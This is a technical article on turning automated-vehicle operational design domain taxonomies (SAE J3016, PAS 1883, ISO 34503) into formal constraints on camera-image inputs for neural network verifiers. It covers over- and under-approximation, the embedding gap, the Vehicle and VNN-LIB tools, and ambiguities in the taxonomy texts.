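# Translating operational design domain taxonomies into formal constraints on neural network inputs

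## What an operational design domain is and what a neural network verifier needs

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which an automated vehicle should be able to drive itself, such as the kinds of road, weather, light and traffic. Neural network verification is a family of methods for proving that a network's output meets some requirement for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Automated vehicles use neural networks to find lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images, so a natural goal is to prove that such a network works throughout the vehicle's ODD. This is difficult because an ODD consists of words and physical quantities, such as a lane width in metres or rainfall in millimetres per hour, whereas a proof requires a precisely defined set of the numerical arrays that the network receives as input.

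### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a document from SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. J3016 is best known for its levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0 (none) to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person reasonably could. Its first version used the term "driving mode", which the committee later dropped as imprecise. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or roadway characteristics that must be present or absent.

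J3016 defines an ODD but does not list ODD attributes, the named conditions such as rainfall intensity or lane type that an ODD would have to specify one by one. The "taxonomy" in its title is a taxonomy of automation levels. The committee says that because ODDs vary so widely, it chose to give less detail about their attributes than about the roles of the system and its user. Its examples include a driverless vehicle that stays within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

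According to SAE International, a feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables go into it, and operates as designed only when all of those variables meet their criteria. Mathematically, an ODD is therefore a conjunction of conditions. For example, the road type must be right, the rain must be light enough, and it must be day.

SAE International does not count every brief change in conditions as an exit from the ODD. Its example is a Level 3 highway feature (one that drives itself but may ask a person to take over) whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system can continue using a digital map or the vehicle in front. It asks the person to take over only when the lines stay hidden for longer. The network will therefore receive images without lane lines in ordinary operation, although a literal reading of the ODD excludes them.

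For lists of attributes one has to turn to other documents, two of which date from 2020. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE's wing, released a framework and lexicon for describing ODDs that April, as Shuttleworth reported in *SAE best practice establishes definitions for ODD* (2020). The list that fed into an international standard came out in August of the same year as PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can issue quickly and that does not have the standing of a British Standard.) Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorted the attributes into three branches, and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard with the number ISO 34503, has the same three:

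- Scenery covers what stays in its place, such as the type of road, lane markings, junctions and tunnels. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too, since an element can change without going anywhere.
- Environmental conditions include rainfall, fog and illumination. Connectivity is also in this branch, for instance whether the vehicle can communicate with roadside equipment.
- Dynamic elements are the density of traffic, the types of road user and the speed of the automated vehicle itself. Parked cars belong here as well.

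A whole ODD can be short. Khastgir reproduces one from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows shared spaces only, wind up to 15 m/s, rainfall up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, day or night, and the presence of pedestrians, animals and other non-motorised traffic. A short ODD can still cover a wide range of conditions, because under the 2020 specification, including a broad attribute also includes all of its sub-attributes, even those not listed.

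Attributes can also depend on one another. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, which is hard to express in a plain checklist of permitted values. The 2020 specification left the format of an ODD open. ISO added format rules that cover inclusions, exclusions, conditional statements and the need for objective boundaries.

After ISO 34503 was published, BSI (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using it. BSI added examples and more on the grammar of ODD statements, and removed what ISO 34503 had superseded. ISO 34503 is therefore the source for the attribute list itself. It is still in its first edition. ISO listed no successor in June 2026, and BSI's catalogue marked ISO's text as current in August.

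SAE International, by contrast, has just revised J3016. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is dated 20 September 2026, has 52 pages where the 2021 edition had 41, and gives new one-line descriptions of the levels. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving "under defined conditions", with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. The document is still a set of definitions, and SAE International states that it is not a safety standard. Anyone whose safety case quotes the 2021 definition of the ODD should now check it against the 2026 text. ISO's counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still the listed edition in July 2026.

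### Designed for, deployed in, driving through

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (TOD), which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will have to work, and the current operational domain (COD), which is the set of conditions around the vehicle right now. An ODD specifies a system, whereas a TOD describes an environment and is the same for any company's vehicle operating there.

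A shuttle whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow might operate in a town where it snows a few days each winter. Snow is then part of the target operational domain (TOD) but outside the ODD. When it snows, the current operational domain (COD) is outside the ODD, and the shuttle has to carry out a fallback manoeuvre such as a safe stop.

ISO is not entirely consistent about whether the TOD or the ODD is the larger set. It says that the TOD is often larger, then that it expects the ODD in general to contain the TOD, and then allows for both. According to ISO, the developer needs measures to reduce the risk where the TOD is larger, and no ODD definition will in practice cover everything that can occur in a TOD. A proof about a network over its ODD therefore won't cover everything either. The proof applies at a given moment only if the COD lies inside the ODD, which someone or something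 has to check while the vehicle drives. Requirements for such monitoring are outside the scope of the ISO standard.

### Images as arrays, and what a verifier does with them

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, a common size in verification research, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has more than six million.

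Cameras commonly store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and engineers often rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 before it goes into the network. One small image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the input space is the set of all such points. Each number has 256 possible values, so there are 256^3072 different images, or about 10^7398. Nearly all of them look like the static on an untuned television, and a camera on a road could produce only a tiny fraction of them.

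A network is a function f that turns these 3,072 numbers into a few output numbers. A traffic sign classifier outputs one score for each type of sign and chooses the type with the highest score. The network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds them up. In a very common design, the unit then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU.

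A verifier is a program that takes in three things: the network f, a set X of input arrays, and a condition on the output. The statement it tries to settle is

for every x in X, f(x) meets the condition.

The verifier can return a proof that the statement is true, a counterexample (an array in X for which the condition fails), or neither, because time ran out or the method was too coarse to decide.

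Trying every array in X is infeasible unless X is very small, so verifiers calculate with ranges. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − 2x₂ and applies ReLU, and X allows x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The total is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4 for every image in X. The verifier carries such ranges forward through all the layers. If the lowest possible final score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, the verifier has proved that the network outputs "stop sign" for every image in X.

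Plain ranges are often too loose because they don't record how units depend on each other. If two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 0.4, their difference is always zero, but range arithmetic shows only that it lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Better verifiers keep linear relations between units as well as ranges. When a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, they also split the problem into those two cases and check each separately. Every split can double the number of cases, which is one reason large networks and large input sets are much harder to verify than small ones.

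The verifier needs the set X in mathematical form. The simplest form is a lowest and a highest value for each of the 3,072 numbers, though some tools also accept linear inequalities that relate several numbers. The calculation does not depend on where X came from. If X leaves out every image that a camera produces at dusk, the proof is still valid but does not apply to those images.

### Why a small perturbation is not weather

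The usual choice of X in research is a small neighbourhood of one image. Start from an image c that the network classifies correctly, pick a small number ε, and let X be all arrays x with

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to 3,072,

with each xᵢ still between 0 and 1. Every number in the image may move up or down by at most ε, independently of all the others. Mathematicians call the largest single change the L-infinity distance, so X is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around c. The output condition is that the answer stays the same. In symbols, if c shows a sign of type k, the score for k must exceed every other score throughout X.

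This set comes from work on adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer, and it suits that purpose well. A typical radius is 8/255, which lets each number move by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in either direction. Even at this radius the set contains roughly 17^3072 images, and a proof covers all of them.

The ball describes driving conditions poorly, both in what it includes and in what it leaves out. Most of the images in it are c with faint random speckle, which models some sensor noise reasonably well but does not model weather. Fog and dusk change many pixels together, in a pattern that depends on the scene. The ball also leaves out ordinary changes. Suppose a dark strip of road has the value 0.2 and the white lane line beside it has 0.8. If the camera turns just enough to shift the image sideways by one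 pixel, the pixel at the border changes by 0.6, about nineteen times the permitted 8/255. Halving the light takes the white line from 0.8 to 0.4, a change nearly thirteen times the limit.

Making ε larger does not help. Once ε reaches 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image in which every pixel value is 0.5. A network would then have to classify that grey image as both a stop sign and a speed limit sign, because it lies in the balls around pictures of each, and no network can do this. Even at much smaller values of ε, the ball contains images so washed out that they have no correct label.

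An L-infinity ball is also centred on a single photograph, whereas an ODD covers roads that nobody has photographed yet. Even a thousand balls around a thousand photographs cover only images close to those photographs. The radius ε measures a difference in brightness and cannot be converted into millimetres of rain per hour or degrees of sun elevation, so robustness at 8/255 does not establish how much rain a network can cope with.

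The task is to translate an ODD such as "motorways, daylight, rainfall up to 10 mm/h" into conditions on pixel values that a verifier can take as X, and to record which parts of the ODD those conditions capture and which they leave out. Safety engineers face this task when they write the ODD and the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy, and want to cite a proof in the safety case. Verification engineers face it when they need an X to run the tool. Assessors, who may work for a regulator, a certification body or an insurer, later receive a claim that a network "is verified across its ODD" and have to find out which set of arrays the verifier was given.

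## What a correct translation would have to be

A translation of an ODD into conditions on pixel values is right or wrong relative to the set of images the camera could deliver while the vehicle is inside its ODD. The definition of that set has three parts.

- W is the set of world states. A world state is a full description of the vehicle's surroundings at one moment, with every surface, every light source and the air in between. It includes facts that no sensor records, such as whether a roadside transmitter is working.
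- The ODD is a subset of W, containing the states that meet all of its conditions.
- S is the sensing map. For each world state w, S(w) is the set of input arrays that the network could receive. It is a set because sensor noise makes two photographs of the same scene slightly different. S covers every step up to the network's input, including cropping and rescaling.

The feasible input set F is then

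F = ⋃ S(w), taken over all w in the ODD.

An array belongs to F if at least one world state inside the ODD could produce it. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, call nearly the same set the feasible input space and note that, in general, one cannot compute or represent it directly.

Some requirements concern only the output, for example that the steering command never exceeds a limit. The verifier then checks the requirement for every x in F. Other requirements depend on the world state. A lane detector should report a lane only where there is one, so the engineer needs one feasible input set from the states with a lane, another from the states without, and a separate proof for each.

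### Constraints that are too large or too small

Let C be the set of arrays that satisfy the input constraint someone has actually written. Ideally C equals F.

If C contains all of F and possibly more, it is an over-approximation. A proof over C then covers every image in F, so it holds for the ODD. A counterexample is less informative because the failing array may be an image that no camera could produce.

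If C lies inside F, it is an under-approximation. Any counterexample is then an image that could occur in the ODD, so the fault is real. But a proof does not cover any part of F outside C.

A two-pixel camera can show both errors. One pixel points at asphalt, which reflects 20% of the light, and the other at a lane line, which reflects 80%. The ODD has one attribute, the light level L, which is 1 in full daylight and must be at least 0.5. Without noise, the pixel values are x₁ = 0.2L and x₂ = 0.8L, so F is the line segment from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8).

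The simplest constraint bounds each pixel separately, with 0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 and 0.4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.8. This box over-approximates the ODD. Suppose a network reports a lane line whenever x₂ − x₁ > 0.1. The smallest difference in the box is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the verifier proves that the network reports a line for every input in the box, and therefore for every input in the ODD.

Now suppose the network reports a line whenever x₂ − 2x₁ > 0.1. On the segment this quantity equals 0.4L, which is at least 0.2, so this network is also right throughout the ODD. The verifier nevertheless returns the counterexample (0.2, 0.4), where the quantity is 0. To produce that image, the asphalt would have to be in full daylight and the line in half light, which can't happen in a world with a single light level. (On a real street a shadow could do it. Once W includes shadows, the same array may become a genuine failure.)

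The opposite error occurs if an engineer has photographs only from light levels between 0.6 and 1, and so writes x₂ = 4x₁ with 0.12 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2. A network that reports a line whenever x₂ > 0.45 passes, because x₂ is at least 0.48 on this set. But at light level L = 0.5 the line has the value x₂ = 0.4, so the network misses it.

The exact constraint is x₂ = 4x₁ with 0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2, and a verifier that accepts linear relations between pixels could use it. It stops being exact as soon as the camera has noise. If each pixel can be off by up to 0.01, independently of the other, F widens into a band:

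0.09 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.21, 0.39 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.81, |x₂ − 4x₁| ≤ 0.05.

The noiseless equation is now an under-approximation, and a poor one, since a line covers none of the band's area.

Both errors occur with real networks. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes the next waypoint from a camera image. When they let every pixel range over its full scale, verification always produced counterexamples far from anything seen in practice, such as images without texture, and experts rejected them. They also considered it "practically impossible" to write a condition like "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on the input. Instead, they recorded the values that neurons near the output took on the training data, and verified the network over a set built from those values. They acknowledge that such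 a set can be an under-approximation, so their proof depends on a monitor that warns when a value leaves the set during driving.

An under-approximation can also come from testing only the extremes. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA. At each point of a route, they rendered a clear image and an image of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, then verified the network on every blend of the two. On an urban arterial road, a network trained only on clear images had an average steering bias of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, so it would have passed a check of those images alone. The bias was largest at 41% fog and 60% low sun, where it reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the tolerance. The car left its lane in both conditions, but those laps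 used full-strength conditions, so the failures at intermediate blends do not by themselves explain the lane departures.

Sets of blends can also contain impossible images. A blend of a day frame and a night frame keeps the daytime shadows where they were, only fainter, whereas a real sunset lengthens them. The set therefore includes some arrays outside F and misses many inside it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common approach as a union of small regions around the training images, which has the same two problems. In either case, neither a proof nor a counterexample applies to the ODD without further argument. The missing images are the worse problem for a safety case, because a proof gives no sign of what C left out, whereas an engineer can judge whether a counterexample is a possible image.

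### Which attributes have an exact counterpart in the pixels

An ODD attribute has an exact pixel-level counterpart if some condition on the input array is true for every image from a state where the attribute holds, and false for every image from a state where it fails. The test for this is short:

An attribute of the operational design domain can be translated exactly into a constraint on network inputs if and only if no input array can arise both from a state where the attribute holds and from one where it fails.

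If a state where the attribute holds and a state where it doesn't can produce the same array, any condition on the array will be wrong about one of them, because it must either accept or reject that array. If no two such states can produce the same array, the correct condition is that some state where the attribute holds could produce the array, although nobody may know how to write this as a formula.

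In the noiseless two-pixel world, the light level passes the test because the image determines it through L = 5x₁. Suppose the world also contains a road with fresh asphalt that reflects 10% and worn paint that reflects 40%. At L = 0.8, inside the ODD, this road gives the image (0.08, 0.32). The original road gives the same image at L = 0.4, outside the ODD. The attribute "L is at least 0.5" now fails the test, although neither the attribute nor the camera has changed.

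The answer thus depends on the sensor as well as on which world states W contains. A second camera, a sequence of frames or a separate light meter might distinguish the two roads. Strictly speaking, noise makes even the easy case of a single known road fail close to the threshold, because with an error of 0.01 per pixel, light levels of 0.49 and 0.51 can produce the same array. Almost any limit on a continuous quantity will fail in the same way, so the useful question is how much the inputs from the two sides of the limit overlap. For the light level on a known road, the overlap is a narrow band around the threshold. For an attribute such as connectivity, it can be total, because the road looks the same whether or not a roadside unit is responding, and a constraint for that attribute would then exclude nothing.

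A proof is still possible if the test fails, because a verifier can work with an over-approximation of F. The proof will then cover the shared images whichever state produced them, but the engineer can't tell from a shared image whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. The problem is harder if the two states require different outputs, because a network gives one output per image and cannot satisfy both. Yang and Rinard allow for this by assigning each image a set of possible true answers and taking the network's largest error against any of them.

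A classifier's failure to detect an attribute is not evidence that the attribute fails the test. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers of the Audi network, and it did little better than chance, although cars in the next lane are often plainly visible in a photograph. The network had probably discarded information it didn't need for its output, which is also the researchers' explanation.

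Since an ODD is a conjunction of conditions, we can translate each attribute separately and require all the resulting constraints at once. If each constraint is an over-approximation, their combination is one as well, and proofs remain valid. However, the combination can admit images that no state in the ODD produces. For example, suppose an ODD requires that L is at least 0.5 and that the road has the original surface. The image (0.08, 0.32) satisfies the light constraint because fresh asphalt produces it at L = 0.8, and it satisfies the surface constraint because the original road produces it at L = 0.4. No single state meets both conditions and produces this image, so it is not in F. Such extra images can cause counterexamples that a joint translation would have avoided.

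### The embedding gap

The two-pixel ODD is a statement about L, but the verifier works with x₁ and x₂. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) studies this mismatch for neural networks in general. People write requirements about meaningful quantities, such as distances in metres, and an embedding function converts these into the numbers the network receives. The paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about the network's numbers with a proof about the surrounding system.

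Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line, p and q, and outputs a change of sideways velocity v. The car provably stays on the road, given limits on gusts and sensor error, if the network satisfies

|v + 2p − q| < 1.25 whenever p and q both lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres.

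The network does not receive metres. The embedding function rescales the range from −4 to 4 metres to the range from 0 to 1, so the inputs are x₁ = (p + 4)/8 and x₂ = (q + 4)/8. Vehicle, the specification language that the paper presents, lets the engineer write the requirement in metres and state the rescaling as part of it. The compiler then solves for the original quantities, p = 8x₁ − 4 and q = 8x₂ − 4, and substitutes them throughout. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the requirement becomes

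2.75 < v + 16x₁ − 8x₂ < 5.25.

Vehicle passes this to the verifier Marabou as two queries, one for each way of violating the double inequality. If neither query has a solution, the requirement holds. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres so the engineer can see where the car was.

The substitution is necessary because VNN-LIB, the standard query format for verifiers and the one used in their annual competition, has variables only for the network itself. In SMT-LIB, the comparable format for general-purpose logic solvers, a compiler can declare any number of extra variables, so it could declare p and q and add the two equations. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey explain in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that the restriction is deliberate, because most verifiers start from the network's inputs and push sets of values through it.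 The compiler therefore has to eliminate every other quantity before it writes the query.

In their example, a network receives a + b and a − b, and the specification says that a and b are positive. The compiler has to solve for a and b, which gives a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and b = (x₁ − x₂)/2, and then require both to be positive. For the noiseless two-pixel camera, the same procedure gives L = 5x₁, and substituting this yields the constraint found earlier, x₂ = 4x₁ with 0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2.

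Solving such equations one number at a time is slow, since the work can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns, and even a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels. The compiler avoids most of this work by treating whole arrays as single variables where it can. In tests with up to 6,000 inputs, its running time grew linearly with input size.

The method depends on the equations having a solution. If no equation determines a variable, the algorithm in that paper stops with an error. A noisy two-pixel camera has three unknowns (the light level L and one noise value per pixel) but only two equations. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which the Vehicle paper also mentions, can still remove L by combining inequalities, and the result is the band given above.

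*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version of VNN-LIB on 14 December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its grammar. A query can now refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to values in hidden layers, but it still cannot declare a free variable for a physical quantity such as rainfall.

Version 2.0's support for several networks does let a query constrain a physical quantity such as rainfall or light level, if someone expresses an image model as a network that takes the quantity as input and outputs an image. The query can declare this network next to the perception network and require the image model's output to equal the perception network's input. The physical quantity is then a network input, which the grammar allows. Under version 1.0, people had to merge the two networks into one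 file, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed. Not every verifier will accept such a query, since a tool may support version 2.0 for single networks only.

### Why a camera is harder than a unit conversion

The car controller's embedding function is (p + 4)/8. An engineer chose it, it fits on one line, and it has an inverse. For images, Cordeiro and colleagues give normalisation and resizing as examples of embedding functions. These are also simple operations, but they are applied to a finished photograph. An ODD describes the road and the weather, so its embedding function has to be the whole sensing map S.

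No one can write S down in full. The value of a single pixel depends on the material and angle of the surface it shows, every lamp and reflection that lights it, the air in between, and the camera's lens, exposure and sensor noise. A complete formula would have to include all of these for every street in the ODD, including streets nobody has surveyed. Yang and Rinard could write out their observation process because they modelled an idealised road with only two unknowns, the camera's offset and angle.

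S has no inverse either, because a small truck nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Even with a perfect formula, the compiler could not recover the truck's size and distance from the image. Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle is "not currently easily applicable" to computer vision, but their reason is that the field lacks clearly defined criteria for a correct answer.

In practice, engineers replace S with a model S′ that they can write down, such as a formula for fog or a simulator. The resulting set is certain to over-approximate F if S(w) lies inside S′(w) for every w in the ODD, meaning that the model can produce every image the real camera could. A verifier cannot check this condition, because it concerns the camera and the world, not the network.

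Resemblance between images is weak evidence that a translation is correct. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog and compared it with the fog that CARLA renders. The formula matched the rendered images fairly well in the road area, with an R² of 0.848, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, and the researchers abandoned the formula. CARLA's fog is also only a model, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is closer to what a real camera would record.

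## Turning the written ODD into measurable predicates

Whatever model of the camera an engineer uses, they have to run it on the world states inside the ODD. The written ODD must therefore define which world states are inside and which are outside. The usual method is to turn each condition into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a given world state, such as "the rainfall is at most 10 mm/h". Joining the predicates with "and", "or" and "not" produces a single logical formula.

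### From sentences to a formula

Shakeri (2024) defines a small grammar for such formulas in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Every attribute has a data type, the set of values it can take. Road type might be motorway, regional or rural, the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a real number. A statement compares an attribute with a value using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. Statements can be negated and joined with "and" to form a specification. Each attribute has a value at each time and place, so a specification is either true or false at that time and place. The ODD is the set of all combinations of attribute values that make the specification true.

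An attribute is a function from the set of world states W to the attribute's data type. Shakeri objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" because lists such as ISO's describe roads and weather in general. The taxonomy supplies the variables, and only a particular system's ODD limits their values.

Shakeri's example is a system that may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. With ∧ for "and", the formula is

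road type = motorway ∧ pedestrian present = false ∧ speed < 60 km/h.

Even this short translation changes the meaning in two places. "Up to 60 km/h" normally includes 60, but the formula excludes it. More seriously, the sentence specifies that pedestrians are prohibited, while the formula specifies that none are present. If a car breaks down on a motorway and its driver walks along the hard shoulder, the scene is still within the written ODD because pedestrians remain prohibited there, but the formula excludes it. For a pedestrian detector, the formula would remove the images that matter most.

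*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, warns that the rules of a road do not reliably show how people on it will behave, so an ODD may have to specify both.

### Quantities and categories

Attributes with physical units are the easiest to turn into predicates. Many of the familiar thresholds come from Khastgir's 2020 specification, the ancestor of ISO 34503:

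| Attribute | Unit | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | mm/h | light below 2.5; moderate 2.5 to 7.6; heavy 7.6 to 50; violent 50 to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Ambient light | lux | night below 1; low ambient light 1 to 2,000; day above 2,000 |
| Cloud cover | oktas (eighths of the sky) | clear 0 to 1; few clouds 1 to 2; scattered 3 to 4; broken 5 to 7; overcast 8 |
| Wind | m/s | thirteen bands of the Beaufort scale, from calm (up to 0.2) to hurricane force (32.7 and over) |
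| Mist and fog | metres of meteorological optical range (MOR) | none |

The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance light travels through air before a beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Lux is the unit for the amount of light that falls on a surface, per unit area.

The bands for rain, wind and cloud are suggestions, and anyone writing an ODD may choose others. "Heavy rain" therefore needs numbers before it can serve as a limit. Even with numbers, some boundary values need a decision. Rain of exactly 7.6 mm/h is both moderate and heavy, and a wind of 5.45 m/s falls between a gentle breeze, which ends at 5.4, and a moderate one, which starts at 5.5. Khastgir gives wind speeds to the nearest 0.1 m/s, so a formula needs a rounding rule or a single cut-off.

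The place and method of measurement also matter. Beaufort speeds apply 10 metres above open flat ground, well above the roof of a car. Wind needs two numbers: an average over a period such as 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust value, the highest 3-second average. Daylight can be defined by the sun's elevation in degrees or by the 2,000 lux threshold, and the two can give different results under thick storm clouds.

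Categorical attributes have no unit. For example, a junction may be a roundabout, which may be normal, compact, double, large or mini, with or without signals, and a place is either in a school zone or not. Such attributes can only usefully be compared for equality, since "greater than motorway" has no meaning. Definitions set the boundaries of each category, and ISO requires anyone who uses its road types to define them because names for roads vary between regions. A map or a legal register then determines whether a predicate such as "in a school zone" is true.

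Other categories depend on a continuous quantity. ISO divides lane markings into clear, blurred, absent and temporary, but paint wears away gradually, so "clear" has no natural cutoff. ISO requires the writer of an ODD to give an objective measurement for every attribute. For lane markings, that could be a minimum contrast between the paint and the asphalt.

### Ambiguities in the taxonomy text

Some passages of the 2020 specification can't go into a formula as they stand.

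The clearest case is snowfall, which Khastgir grades by "human-inferred visibility", with light snow above 1 km, moderate snow from 0.5 to 1 km and heavy snow below 0.5 km. A person must judge the visibility, and the grades apply only where snow alone limits the view, so a mixture of snow and fog has no grade. Khastgir grades snow this way because snowfall rates are hard to measure, and because the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. But these grades do not meet ISO's requirement for objective measurement. The Capri trial's permission for "light or moderate snow" has the same weakness. An engineer can replace the grade with a minimum meteorological optical range (MOR), which an instrument can measure, although MOR does not distinguish snow from fog.

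In the cloud bands, a sky with one okta of cloud is both "clear" and "few clouds", which is a type of partly cloudy sky. Suppose an ODD allows clear skies and excludes partly cloudy ones. If c is the number of oktas, the formula is

c ≤ 1 ∧ not (1 ≤ c ≤ 7),

which only a cloudless sky satisfies. Someone who reads the first half alone would let the vehicle drive at one okta. Khastgir also defines "clear" in words, as no possibility that cloud will even partly obscure the sun. One okta doesn't guarantee that, because the cloud may be in front of the sun.

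Rainfall in mm/h is an average over time and area. Khastgir requires the writer to state both, for example the average at a rain gauge over one minute or the average over one pixel of a rainfall radar map. A single camera frame therefore has no rainfall value in this sense. At an average of 10 mm/h, one sixth of a millimetre falls in a minute. If all of it falls within ten seconds, the intensity during those seconds is 60 mm/h, which is violent rain. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 300 frames in that time, and all of them are inside an ODD that allows "up to 10 mm/h" averaged over a minute. Khastgir warns that rain at the vehicle's exact location can be much heavier than the average.

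One of the specification's sample ODDs also contains what is probably a mistake. It allows curved roads with "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which literally means a radius of less than 1/500 of a metre, or 2 millimetres, and so excludes every bend on every real road. The intended limit was almost certainly a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which is the same as a radius above 500 metres because curvature is one divided by the radius. A program will apply the 2-millimetre limit as written, even though a person who knows roads would correct it without noticing.

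### Inclusions, exclusions and silence

An inclusion such as "we allow [motorways, radial roads, distributor roads]" becomes an "or" over the listed values, and an exclusion becomes a negation. Khastgir's sample has a conditional rule, "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]", which becomes

not (rainfall > 0 ∧ road type = motorway).

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the grammar can already express simple ones, because "if P then Q" is equivalent to "not (P and not Q)". ISO repeats Khastgir's conditional example, a lower top speed in rain, with the same two numbers but in km/h instead of mph. Anyone who copies ISO's numbers into an ODD written in mph raises both limits by about 60%.

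Rules about duration go beyond that grammar. ISO lets a manufacturer set a boundary such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", and whether a vehicle is inside it depends on the previous two minutes as well as the present. The formula then needs an extra variable for how long the heavy rain has lasted, with a limit of 120 seconds.

A formula that combines conditions can be wrong if it doesn't record which features belong together. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of a vehicle that cannot turn right at roundabouts. A search of a scenario database for "not (right turn and roundabout)" also rejects a drive in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout, although the vehicle can handle both. The correct predicate is that there is no roundabout at which the vehicle turns right. Similarly, "At least two lanes with at least 3.7 m width", from Khastgir's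 sample, doesn't specify whether the third lane of a three-lane road may be narrower, or whether the vehicle may drive in that lane.

An ODD text also leaves a great deal out. If it never mentions tunnels, a restrictive reading excludes them because it allows only listed items, while a permissive reading includes them because it forbids only listed items. Connected Places Catapult points out that a restrictive reading also excludes things for which the taxonomy has no word, but that their status under a permissive reading is undefined. It suggests adding an item called "other" at each level of the taxonomy, so that an ODD could exclude unusual junctions without naming them all. "Restrictive" and "permissive" are easy to confuse, and Connected Places Catapult's own document later calls "Motorways only" permissive, contrary to its definition.

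Shakeri assumes the permissive reading for attributes that a specification does not mention. This is the cautious choice for a proof, because the permissive ODD contains every world state that the restrictive one does.

A broad attribute includes its sub-attributes, so "rain" on its own includes cloudbursts above 100 mm/h under either reading. In ISO's example, the ODD of a system that can handle only light rain must therefore state the limit of 2.5 mm/h. Similarly, an ODD that names a zone includes everything inside it unless another rule excludes it.

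This rule makes an ODD sensitive to changes in the taxonomy. If a later version adds a sub-attribute, or extends "heavy rain" to higher rainfall rates, an old ODD may allow conditions the system was not designed for. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD to one version of the taxonomy and having every tool check that version.

### Machine-readable ODDs

Writing an ODD in code makes many of these decisions explicit. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns ISO's taxonomy into templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. This version is restrictive. Each field has a type and, where suitable, a permitted range, and Pkl reports an error if someone enters a speed limit of 31 in a template with a maximum of 30.

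A range check is useful only if its limits are right. The template accepts lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, so it would reject the 3.7-metre lanes in Khastgir's sample. If an engineer leaves the width out, Pkl fills in 2.7 metres. Skoglund and colleagues say the main difficulty is mapping between the code and the taxonomy's concepts. They rate human readability as only partly achieved, because the code does not refer directly to the taxonomy and someone has to preserve each parameter's meaning by hand.

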